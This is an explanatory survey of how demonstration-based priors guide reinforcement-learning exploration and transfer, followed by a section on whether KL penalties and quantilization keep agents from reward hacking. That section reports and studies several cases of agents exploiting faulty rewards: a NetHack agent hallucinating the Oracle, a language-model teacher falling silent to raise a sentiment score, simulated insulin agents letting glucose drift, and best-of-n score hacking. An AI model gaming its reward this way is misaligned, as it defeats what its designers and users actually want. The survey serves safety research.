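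ExPerior has no such theorem, but in experiments its regret grew roughly in proportion to the entropy of the best option, a measure of how evenly the best choice was spread across tasks. The table compares ExPerior with an agent that knew the true distribution of tasks.

| How much the best option varied | ExPerior, right type of prior | ExPerior, least informative prior | ExPerior, wrong type of prior (bell curve) | True distribution known |
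|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.7 | 11.6 | 546.5 | 0.9 |
| Moderately | 6.8 | 25.7 | 492.5 | 7.3 |
| A lot | 24.5 | 41.3 | 461.8 | 21.5 |

Assuming the wrong type of prior did far more harm than assuming as little as possible. Mistakes by the experts mattered less. In a separate test, one version of ExPerior had a regret of 9.1 with perfect experts, 9.8 with experts who chose at random three-quarters of the time, and 22.8 with experts who always chose at random.

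Balazadeh and colleagues also tried the boat-and-chest problem on a 30 by 30 grid, with the chest hidden in different columns of the bottom row. Only the experts knew where it was. The learner's chest came from the same distribution as the experts' chests and stayed in place throughout training. With 1,000 demonstrations, ExPerior earned more reward than the comparison methods, whether the chest was always in the corner or could be in any column.

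## How far does guidance from one task help on another?

People often have recordings of similar tasks but none of the task the agent has to learn. A prior learned from those recordings can speed up exploration if the tasks have enough in common, but can slow it down otherwise.

Suppose the agent's prior favours one door in every room of the twenty-room building, giving it a probability of 0.8 and each other door about 0.067. If someone moves the treasure so that the new route uses the favoured door in 15 rooms and another door in five, the agent needs about 22 million rollouts on average. It would need 87 if the favoured door were right in every room, and about 10^12 if it guessed at random. When the favoured door is right in 11 rooms, the agent is still about 2.5 times faster than random guessing, but when it is right in only ten, the agent is about five times slower.

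*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) defines *negative transfer* as doing worse on a new task than a learner that starts without the old knowledge and has the same budget for that task. Whether it happens depends on what has changed between the tasks.

| What changes | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Building a different structure from the same blocks | The movements that make up a solution |
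| The objects | Picking up a mug the robot has never seen | The visible cues for where and how to grasp |
| The layout | Crossing a new maze or driving in a new city | Local features, such as doorways and lanes, and how to get past them |
| The body | Using a different robot arm | What the observations and commands mean |

### Same blocks, new structure

In the stacking experiment by Biza and colleagues, the agent learned to build 14 of 16 structures, using priors for each one built from experts on the other 15. The tasks used the same arm, camera and types of block and differed only in the goal, so a good grasp for one structure was usually a good grasp for another.

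An expert that has only built a tower gives meaningless guidance on a half-finished house. To combine 15 experts, Biza and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate which tasks a given state tends to occur in, and ignored the experts for the other tasks. This helped most on the complicated structures.

They also tried starting the agent's Q-network with the weights of the prior's network. This did not noticeably help overall, and on one structure the final success rate fell from 95% to zero. In a small grid game where the agent had to pick fruit in a set order, they compared the action prior with three methods that transfer network weights. Only the action prior solved any of the tasks. In these experiments, a prior over which actions to try helped more on new tasks than weights from a network trained on old ones.

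The prior's threshold rules out some actions that a new task might need. Biza and colleagues found that occasionally taking a completely random action, which would let the agent try these, made exploration succeed less often. They give no figures and did not test the cause. One likely reason is that their tasks take around ten steps, and only a handful of the 8,100 possible actions are useful at each step. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time and each random action ruins the attempt, for example by knocking over the stack, only 35% (0.9^10) of otherwise successful attempts would still succeed. Biza and colleagues suggest that a low threshold already allows plausible actions that no earlier task needed.

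### Keeping every action within reach

A prior can also make good actions likely without excluding any. Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *PARROT*, did this by changing what the agent chooses. Instead of choosing an action, the agent chooses a list of numbers, z, and a fixed network turns z and the camera image s into an action:

a = f(z; s).

Singh and colleagues train this network on recordings of earlier tasks. Sampling z from a standard normal distribution should then produce actions similar to the recorded ones.

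In the earlier example, a robot arm has to pass a post by swinging left (−1) or right (+1). The network could turn almost every negative z into an action near −1 and almost every positive z into one near +1. Then only values of z between −0.05 and 0.05 might lead to actions that hit the post, and a standard bell curve produces those values 4% of the time. With the Gaussian network, 38% of actions hit the post.

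The network is a *normalizing flow*, a chain of steps that can each be undone exactly. Each step splits its numbers into two groups, u and v. It leaves u alone and replaces v with

v × exp(g(u, s)) + h(u, s),

where g and h are ordinary neural networks. To undo the step, we calculate g and h again from u, which has not changed, then subtract h and divide by exp(g). For example, if exp(g) is 2 and h is 3, a v of 0.5 becomes 4, and (4 − 3)/2 gives back 0.5. The division always works because an exponential is never zero. Other steps change u and leave v alone, so the whole chain can alter every number. PARROT uses four steps.

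Being able to run the network backwards has two benefits. It gives the exact probability density of any recorded action,

p(a | s) = p(z) × |det(∂z/∂a)|, where z = f⁻¹(a; s),

so Singh and colleagues can train the flow with the same objective as behavioural cloning. The determinant corrects for stretching. If the network spreads a narrow range of z over a wide range of actions, as it does around the post, each of those actions gets a low density.

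It also means that every action has some z that produces it, so the agent can still learn to take any action. At the start of a new task, the policy draws z from the standard bell curve and so behaves exactly like the prior. Reinforcement learning then changes which z it chooses in each state.

But a possible action can still be very unlikely. If an action requires one of the numbers in z to be above 5, the untrained policy will try it less than once in three million choices.

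Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on a simulated arm that received only small camera images as input and a reward only for success. Scripted programs, not people, produced the 50,000 recordings, which showed the arm grasping or moving more than 50 everyday objects. The new tasks, such as putting a can in a pan, all used objects absent from the recordings.

An agent without the prior made no progress on any task. An agent that started from a policy cloned from the recordings made progress on only two tasks, probably because that policy drew its actions from a single bell curve. PARROT learned much faster than the other methods and reached higher success rates. In two of the other methods, the agent also chose the input to a trained network, but that network might be unable to produce some actions. These methods started about as well as PARROT but stopped improving much earlier.

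About 10,000 recordings were enough for good results, but the kind of recording mattered. A prior trained only on picking up and placing objects worked well for tasks that just needed a grasp, but one trained only on grasping had close to zero success at placing, probably because its recordings never showed the gripper opening. PARROT does not rule out opening the gripper, but the agent still failed to learn to do it. Even on suitable tasks, PARROT needed thousands of attempts to become reliable.

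### From single actions to whole movements

PARROT picks a new action at every step, and its recordings lasted only 25 steps. On a longer task, an agent that chooses each step separately can keep undoing its progress. Suppose people in a corridor go left half the time and right half the time. After 100 steps, an agent that copies these proportions one step at a time ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, it ends up about 32 steps away.

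SPiRL, the method that Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced, therefore uses a prior over *skills*, which are short sequences of actions with a fixed length H. It works as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses H recorded actions into a bell curve q over 10 numbers, z. A decoder network turns z back into H actions.
2. A prior network looks at the state in which the sequence started and predicts z as another bell curve, p(z | s).
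3. On a new task, the policy picks z, and the agent carries out all H decoded actions before picking again.

Training on the recordings minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL(q ‖ standard bell curve) + KL(q ‖ p(z | s)).

The reconstruction error makes z describe the movement accurately. The next term keeps the skills close together around zero, so that a z between two recorded skills also decodes to a sensible movement. The last term trains only the prior, not the encoder. Because q comes first in the KL divergence, this term is large when the prior gives a low probability to any skill that someone used in that state.

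On the new task, the policy maximises the sum over skills of

reward during the skill − α × KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)).

This is the usual KL penalty with skills in place of actions. The algorithm raises α when the policy's divergence from the prior exceeds a chosen target and lowers it when the divergence is below the target. Pertsch and colleagues also found it important to start the policy with the prior's weights.

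In one maze experiment, the recordings showed 85,000 successful routes through small random mazes. The agent then had to find a fixed goal in a larger maze with a different layout, where it received a reward only near the goal.

| What guided exploration | How the agent moved before learning | Did it learn to reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and a prior over them | Went through doorways and along corridors, covering large parts of the maze | Yes |
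| Skills without a prior | Often chose skills that ran into walls | No |
| A prior over single actions | Moved less coherently and covered less of the maze | No |

Skills alone were not enough because a large set of recordings contains many skills, most of them useless in any given situation. In block stacking and a simulated kitchen, an agent with skills but no prior did no better than one learning from scratch, and sometimes did worse. With the prior, the agent learned to build taller stacks than any in the recordings and to combine kitchen tasks in a new order.

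Short skills lose the advantage of committing to a direction, while long ones increase the number of possible skills and slow learning. The decoder doesn't receive the state, so the agent can't react to anything until the skill ends. Pertsch and colleagues tried giving the decoder the state, but reinforcement learning became less stable. As He and Xu point out, a task that needs a movement outside the recorded skills still requires new behaviour, however well the agent chooses among those skills.

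### What a prior is better off not seeing

Neither PARROT nor SPiRL conditions its prior on the goal. A prior with less information can be more useful on a new task.

Suppose a robot has recordings of four tasks. In each one, it grasps a kettle by the handle and moves it to a different corner of the kitchen. If the prior's input shows which task the robot is doing, the prior learns to put nearly all the probability on the right corner. On a fifth task, it may still put nearly all the probability on one corner and only 0.01 on each of the other three. If the new task requires moving the kettle to one of those three, the robot will need about 100 tries.

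A prior that can't see the task has to cover all four. If π_g is the expert's policy for task g and π̄ is the average of these policies, then for any prior π₀,

average of KL(π_g ‖ π₀) = average of KL(π_g ‖ π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π₀).

Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is zero when the prior equals π̄. The best prior is therefore the average policy, which concentrates probability on the actions the tasks share and spreads it out where they differ. Here it always grasps the handle and then picks each corner a quarter of the time, so on the fifth task the robot grasps the handle immediately and needs about four tries to find the corner. Cloning on a mixture of unlabelled recordings produces this average automatically.

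The same reasoning applies to position. In SPiRL's maze, the view was centred on the agent, so the prior could learn to go through doorways but had less opportunity to learn to turn left at a particular spot.

Hiding too much information from a prior makes it useless, because it can't propose a good grasp without the kettle's location. One method that Singh and colleagues compared with PARROT generated whole movements without using information about the scene. Its performance levelled off earlier than PARROT's, but the two methods also differed in other ways. Neither paper compared priors with and without the goal, so their results do not show how much hiding the goal helped.

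Comparing a policy that is given the goal with one that isn't can also guide exploration. Biza and colleagues describe an earlier method that rewards the agent for visiting states where the two policies disagree, such as a crossroads in a maze. The goal affects what to do next in these states.

### Keeping track of what the agent has tried

A fixed prior makes the same suggestions after every failure. Later methods combine priors with a way to avoid repetition.

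SUPE, a 2024 method by Wilcoxson and colleagues, combines skills like SPiRL's with the optimistic labels in ExPLORe. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) report in *Behavioral Exploration* that SUPE also adds a novelty bonus to the agent's own experience.

Behavioral Exploration, Wagenmaker and colleagues' own method, does all its training before the agent starts to explore. It trains a policy to imitate the expert, with two extra inputs: a history of visited states, and a number for how well that history and the rest of the expert's recording together cover the space. The policy learns which actions experts take when they go on to visit states missing from the history. When the agent explores, the policy receives the agent's own history and a high coverage number.

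With a finite number of states, the coverage is

1 / Σ [1 / (N(s) + λ)],

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, λ is a small constant and the sum runs over all states. Suppose there are two rooms, λ is 1, and the agent has visited the left room once. A second visit to the left room gives a coverage of 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75, while a visit to the right room gives 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. A request for high coverage therefore sends the agent right, even if experts went right only 10% of the time. An ordinary clone would need ten attempts on average to do so.

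In simulated mazes, Behavioral Exploration reached unknown goals much sooner than SUPE and ExPLORe, and in a simulated kitchen it did about as well as SUPE. Wagenmaker and colleagues measured how soon the agent first succeeded, with a limit of 20,000 steps in the mazes and 3,000 in the kitchen. Measuring first success over so few steps favours Behavioral Exploration, which needs no training during exploration, over methods that improve gradually.

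In another test, a simulated arm faced a scene with several possible tasks and didn't know which one it was supposed to do. Behavioral Exploration needed only a third to a half as many attempts as cloning to find the right task. Adding random noise to the cloned actions also helped here, but it hurt performance considerably when the robot already knew the task. On a real arm that had to touch each of two objects within five attempts, Behavioral Exploration succeeded about 40% more often than cloning.

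In the maze, kitchen and simulated-arm tests, the goal was unknown but the surroundings matched the recordings, so the results provide little evidence about new layouts. The method also chooses only among behaviours that experts have shown. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open how to explore beyond those behaviours.

### From Boston to Singapore

A new city changes the layout much more than a new maze does, and it can also change the traffic rules. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned a driving policy from recordings of traffic in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The car reached its destination in only 42% of attempts and left the road in 36%.

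Their method, NOMAD, then trained the policy on a map of Singapore. A program placed cars on the map and gave each one a destination, and copies of the policy drove all of them. The reward was 1 for arriving, with a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. At first, a KL penalty with the prior kept the policy close to the Boston clone.

The table shows how often the cars arrived and how realistically they drove. The realism score compares speeds, distances between cars and position on the road with those of human drivers in Singapore.

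| Policy | Arrived (%) | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clone, no practice | 42 | 0.68 |
| Clone of 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore | 55 | 0.70 |
| Practice in Singapore without a prior | 99 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Practice in Singapore with the Boston prior (NOMAD) | 87–94 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the simulator's actions | 88 | 0.81 |

The prior transferred a human-like way of driving from Boston, but it wasn't necessary for reaching the destination. Each scene lasted nine seconds and the cars practised for a billion steps, so trial and error alone could solve the task.

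The weight of the KL penalty controls the trade-off between the two scores. With a heavier penalty, the cars drove more realistically but arrived less often, because the Boston habits kept them from fully adapting to Singapore's roads. A lighter penalty had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues found the best balance at a weight of 0.08, though the cars clearly beat the unpractised clone at every weight they tried.

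Even at that weight, the prior did not preserve every part of the realism score. The part covering speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42 during practice, while the part covering staying on the road and in lane rose from about 0.55 to 0.87.

Practising on the new map mattered, since the policy improved much less in Singapore when it practised in Boston instead. Adding human recordings from Singapore to the practice there helped only modestly. All of these results come from simulation. The cars reached their destinations less often when the surrounding traffic followed recorded paths and did not react to them, but still much more often than cars driven by the clone that had not practised.

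### Reversing direction on a real robot

Transferring something other than a policy sometimes works best. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* with MPAIL2, which learns on a real robot from demonstrations that contain observations but no actions or rewards. It learns a reward function that scores the demonstrations higher than the robot's own behaviour, and a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. To act, it generates many plans, predicts where each would lead, and favours those with the highest predicted reward. A learned policy suggests only a small share of the plans.

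Han and colleagues first trained the robot to push a block or to pick up and place an object. They then trained it to do the same in the opposite direction, starting either from the old networks or from scratch. The table shows average success rates over three runs, in per cent. The best version is the most successful one saved during training, which the researchers identified afterwards.

| New task | Old networks, best version | From scratch, best version | Old networks, last version | From scratch, last version |
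|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the other way | 90 | 88 | 64 | 80 |
| Pick up and place the other way | 94 | 53 | 47 | 43 |

The best versions suggest a clear benefit from guidance on another task. For pushing, the guided robot reached its peak after 20 minutes instead of 50. But it then got worse, and by the end of training the robot that started from scratch was better at pushing. Someone using the method would therefore need to know when to stop training.

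Without the planner, the robot did much worse at pushing when it started from the old networks. Its best success rate was 14%, against 53% when it started from scratch. Cloning also did worse at pushing with the old network, at 16% rather than 26%. On the placing task, both methods did slightly better with the old networks, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

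Han and colleagues think the planner helped because it can ignore the policy's suggestions when they no longer suit the task. A policy trained to push a block left is wrong for pushing it right, but a model of how objects move can remain accurate because the block still moves in the direction of the push.

### A different body

Changing the robot's body can change what every command does. Turning a joint by 10 degrees moves the end of a long arm much further than the end of a short one, and a robot with fewer joints may have no equivalent action.

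He and Xu reviewed 232 works up to November 2026 and found that transfer between bodies works best when the robots share a suitable set of commands. The clearest case is navigation, where researchers trained one policy on six kinds of vehicle and robot, including a four-legged robot and an aerial vehicle, and it also worked on robots not in the training data. The policy only chose where to go next, and each robot's own controller moved it there.

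Transfer between different robot arms is harder. Only a few systems have controlled an unfamiliar arm without any data from it, and only for a few pairs of arms. One of them edits the camera image to show the arm the policy was trained on, then corrects the resulting movements. Other systems need 100 to 1,000 demonstrations from the new arm.

Learning from human videos also involves a change of body, from human to robot. The videos show what happened to the objects but usually not the forces involved or the commands a robot would need. For this reason, He and Xu consider them more reliable as a source of visual features, rewards and task descriptions than of actions to copy.

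Pooling recordings from many robots does not always help. If each collection is narrow and looks different from the others, a policy can learn to recognise which collection a scene came from instead of learning the task. Recording more places and objects tends to help more than recording more demonstrations in each place.

### Choosing what to reuse

An agent with recordings of many tasks has to decide which are relevant to a new task. In *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Yang, Schukat and colleagues, 2025), the agent tries out its stored action sequences when the task changes and selects the one with the highest return as the guide policy in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning. If it finds a better sequence, it adds that to the store. With a sparse reward, though, every stored sequence may earn zero on the new task, which leaves the agent no basis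 for choosing.

He and Xu found no measure of similarity between tasks that could replace such a test. They recommend comparing each method with a learner that has the same budget on the new task but none of the old knowledge. They also graded the evidence for 185 claims of successful transfer. In 145, the comparison isolated the effect of what the researchers had transferred. Only 15 of those also reported how much results varied between runs or trials, and He and Xu found no case where an independent group had repeated the comparison.

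## Does staying close to human behaviour prevent unwanted behaviour?

A prior that makes an agent explore like a person might also stop it from collecting reward in ways nobody wanted, such as the NetHack agent's trick of hallucinating the Oracle. This hope rests on three premises:

1. What people do in a task is mostly acceptable.
2. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to what people do.
3. An agent that stays close in this sense also gets acceptable results.

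Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Such a system could still copy ordinary human mistakes. Their argument also covers only imitation, whereas an agent with a reward searches for whatever earns the most reward.

### Strong and human-like play in games

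Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time and rarely win without help from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from moves. An agent that trains only against copies of itself can learn conventions that people don't share.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which searches for strong moves near those a person would make. On each turn, the Diplomacy version works as follows:

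1. A policy cloned from human games proposes up to 30 likely moves for each player, where a move is a full set of orders.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates the value of the position that each combination of moves leads to.
3. The program simulates the turn many times. Each simulated player chooses moves with probability roughly proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ is the cloned policy and Q(a) is the move's average value so far.
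4. The agent picks its real move from the average of its simulated policies.

The formula in step 3 solves the usual KL objective, with λ as the penalty's weight. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the cloned policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In chess and Go, a similar search won over 85% of games against the cloned policy and predicted human moves slightly better than that policy did.

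Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's KL divergence from the cloned policy eventually falls to at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. If D is 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms. An agent within this limit could still always play a move that the cloned policy plays only once in about 22,000 (e^10) turns. At λ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. The agents stayed much closer to human play than the theorem requires.

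In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of penalty during self-play training. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, while an agent trained by self-play without human data ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. However, three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

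After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a penalty weight of λ = 0.0001, so the penalty hardly constrained them directly. The penalty mattered more for giving the agent a realistic model of the other players. The reward was the game score, which the researchers wanted the agent to maximise. These results therefore show that an agent can be both strong and human-like, but not that a penalty protects against a faulty reward.

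### What an imitator cannot rule out

A KL penalty measures a policy's distance from a model of human behaviour, and that model can differ from how people actually behave. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference undermines the second premise.

The formula behind PostBC, for example, gives one of two possible actions a probability of 1/1,002 even if people never took it in 1,000 visits to a state. This small probability helps an agent explore, but it can also help the agent exploit a faulty reward. If people would never take that action, an agent that always takes it has an infinite divergence from human behaviour, but a divergence of ln 1,002, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

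The imitator has even less basis for ruling out any behaviour in a situation that the recordings don't cover. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on those that take fewer bits to describe. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as before until some new event happens, then do whatever maximises the reward. The recordings can't provide evidence against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened.

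Suppose this hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that people will carry on as usual. It then starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Suppose also that, after the event, the strange strategy requires an action at each step that people acting as usual would take 1% of the time. An agent that follows the strategy pays these KL costs:

| Step after the event | Imitator's probability for the strange action | Cost in nats |
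|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.32 |
| 3 | 90.8% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Each strange action is evidence for the hypothesis that predicts such actions, so the imitator soon expects more of them. The agent's total KL divergence from the imitator therefore never exceeds ln 1,025, or 6.9 nats, however long the agent continues. If the divergence were measured from real people who take the action 1% of the time, it would reach 461 nats after 100 steps.

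The theorem generalises this example. When a simple event happens for the first time, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward from then on with a limited total KL divergence. The limit depends only on how hard the event, the reward and a target level of reward are to describe, so it does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

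They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art at predicting text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was higher when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding a fixed KL budget per conversation.

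With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards the same behaviour. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats it made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence, because the average per token can look small.

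This confirms that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with little measured divergence from the imitator, but not the theorem's more worrying claim that the best strategies for earning reward are simple enough to require little divergence. Silence was an easy pattern to continue, and the harm was mild. The researchers also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

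### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The policy keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If one model assigns 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the policy goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and, with the remaining probability of 0.2, asks a person what to do.

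If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, this policy never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within 10 nats of the policy is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The requests for help become rare over time.

Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this policy, so they could not test it. The policy also makes exploration harder, because the agent can't try an action that any plausible model rules out, even if that action is the one that solves the task.

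### Penalising where the agent ends up

The third premise can fail even when the base policy copies a person perfectly, because small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose a person's insulin doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and an agent lowers the average by 0.1 units to save money. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose, but over 1,000 doses the patient gets 100 units less.

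Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent whose doses stayed close to the base policy's still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure* μ, the share of time the agent spends in each state and takes each action there. Their preferred distance is the *chi-squared divergence*,

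χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure.

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent seeks out something rare. Suppose the agent raises the share of one state–action pair from one in a million to one in a thousand and changes the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.006, but χ² is about 1. If a faulty reward gives a million points for that pair, the average reward rises by about 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when huge errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can get unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper did not seem to have such errors, and a reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot have them.

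Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose the reward the agent receives has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Measuring gains over the base policy in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the agent could be worse than the base policy.

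The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four simulated tasks. The agents trained on a faulty reward, except in the last column.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
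| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results. On glucose control, only the penalty on visited states allowed a real improvement over the base policy. But in the pandemic task, the agent achieved little of the gain possible with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

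A later method trains the agent against the worst reward function that still correlates with the one it receives. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), this method gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best few per cent of what people might do. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up 10 per cent of the probability of what people would do, and samples from them in proportion to how likely people are to take each one. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it would be for a person, so the expected harm is at most 10 times the human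 level.

Quantilization is a stricter limit than a KL budget of the same size. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the human distribution. If people take some disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 1,000. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could take it 32% of the time.

However, the limit weakens over long tasks. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each of 20 actions separately, a harmful sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely as it is under human behaviour, so even a very rare sequence could become certain. Choosing among whole sequences avoids this but is harder to compute. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a multi-step version of quantilization when the number of states is finite.

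Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, approximated quantilizers by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on a faulty reward. On all three tasks, this did better than an agent that maximised that reward. In one task, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward but earned reward for leaning, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. On that task, only the strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also shows that quantilizers' guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

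A related method, often used with language models, is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. Even so, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the true quality can fall as n grows while the score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers that are unusual for the base model, since scores are least reliable for those answers.

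### The weight that permits discovery

All of these methods have a setting for how far the agent may depart from the base policy, and finding rare successes requires some departure. In the twenty-room building, the expert-like prior finds the treasure once in 87 walks. To find it every time, a quantilizer over whole walks must keep at most the top 1/87, which could also make a harmful walk 87 times as likely. With uniform guessing as the prior, the factor would be about 10^12. A better prior therefore helps with both exploration and safety.

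Now suppose the building also has a faulty sensor. One walk in 1,000 under the prior triggers it, and triggering it earns a reward of 1.5 instead of the treasure's 1. The table shows the best policy for each weight α of the usual KL penalty.

| α | Finds the treasure | Triggers the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 93% |

The agent finds the treasure at most about 38% of the time, whatever the weight. Lowering α helps at first, then makes things worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of the same pattern with quantilizers, where optimising harder seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly.

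In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) studied four small games with faulty rewards. For each game they trained a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the fault and a policy that did what the designer wanted. They then checked whether any weight for a penalty on visited states would rank the wanted policy first. In a game where flipping a switch made worthless rocks appear valuable, no weight did so in any of ten runs. In another game, such a weight existed in every run when the policies chose actions in proportion to the exponential of their Q-values, but in only about half the runs when they mostly took the best action. The test compared only these three policies, and an agent trained on the objective might find a different one.

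Their own method simulates the agent's training with and without a surprising reward before learning from it, and discards the experience if the current reward model and Q-values rate the policy trained with it lower. It does not penalise distance from human behaviour. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four games and three simulated robot tasks. But it needs early data free of exploits, and it can't reject an exploit that the reward model has already learned to reward. In five of the seven tasks, simply freezing the early reward model worked as well.

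Gradually reducing the penalty for departing from human behaviour, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft, helps an agent discover more as training goes on. But by the end of training, when the agent is best at finding ways to earn reward, the penalty barely constrains it.
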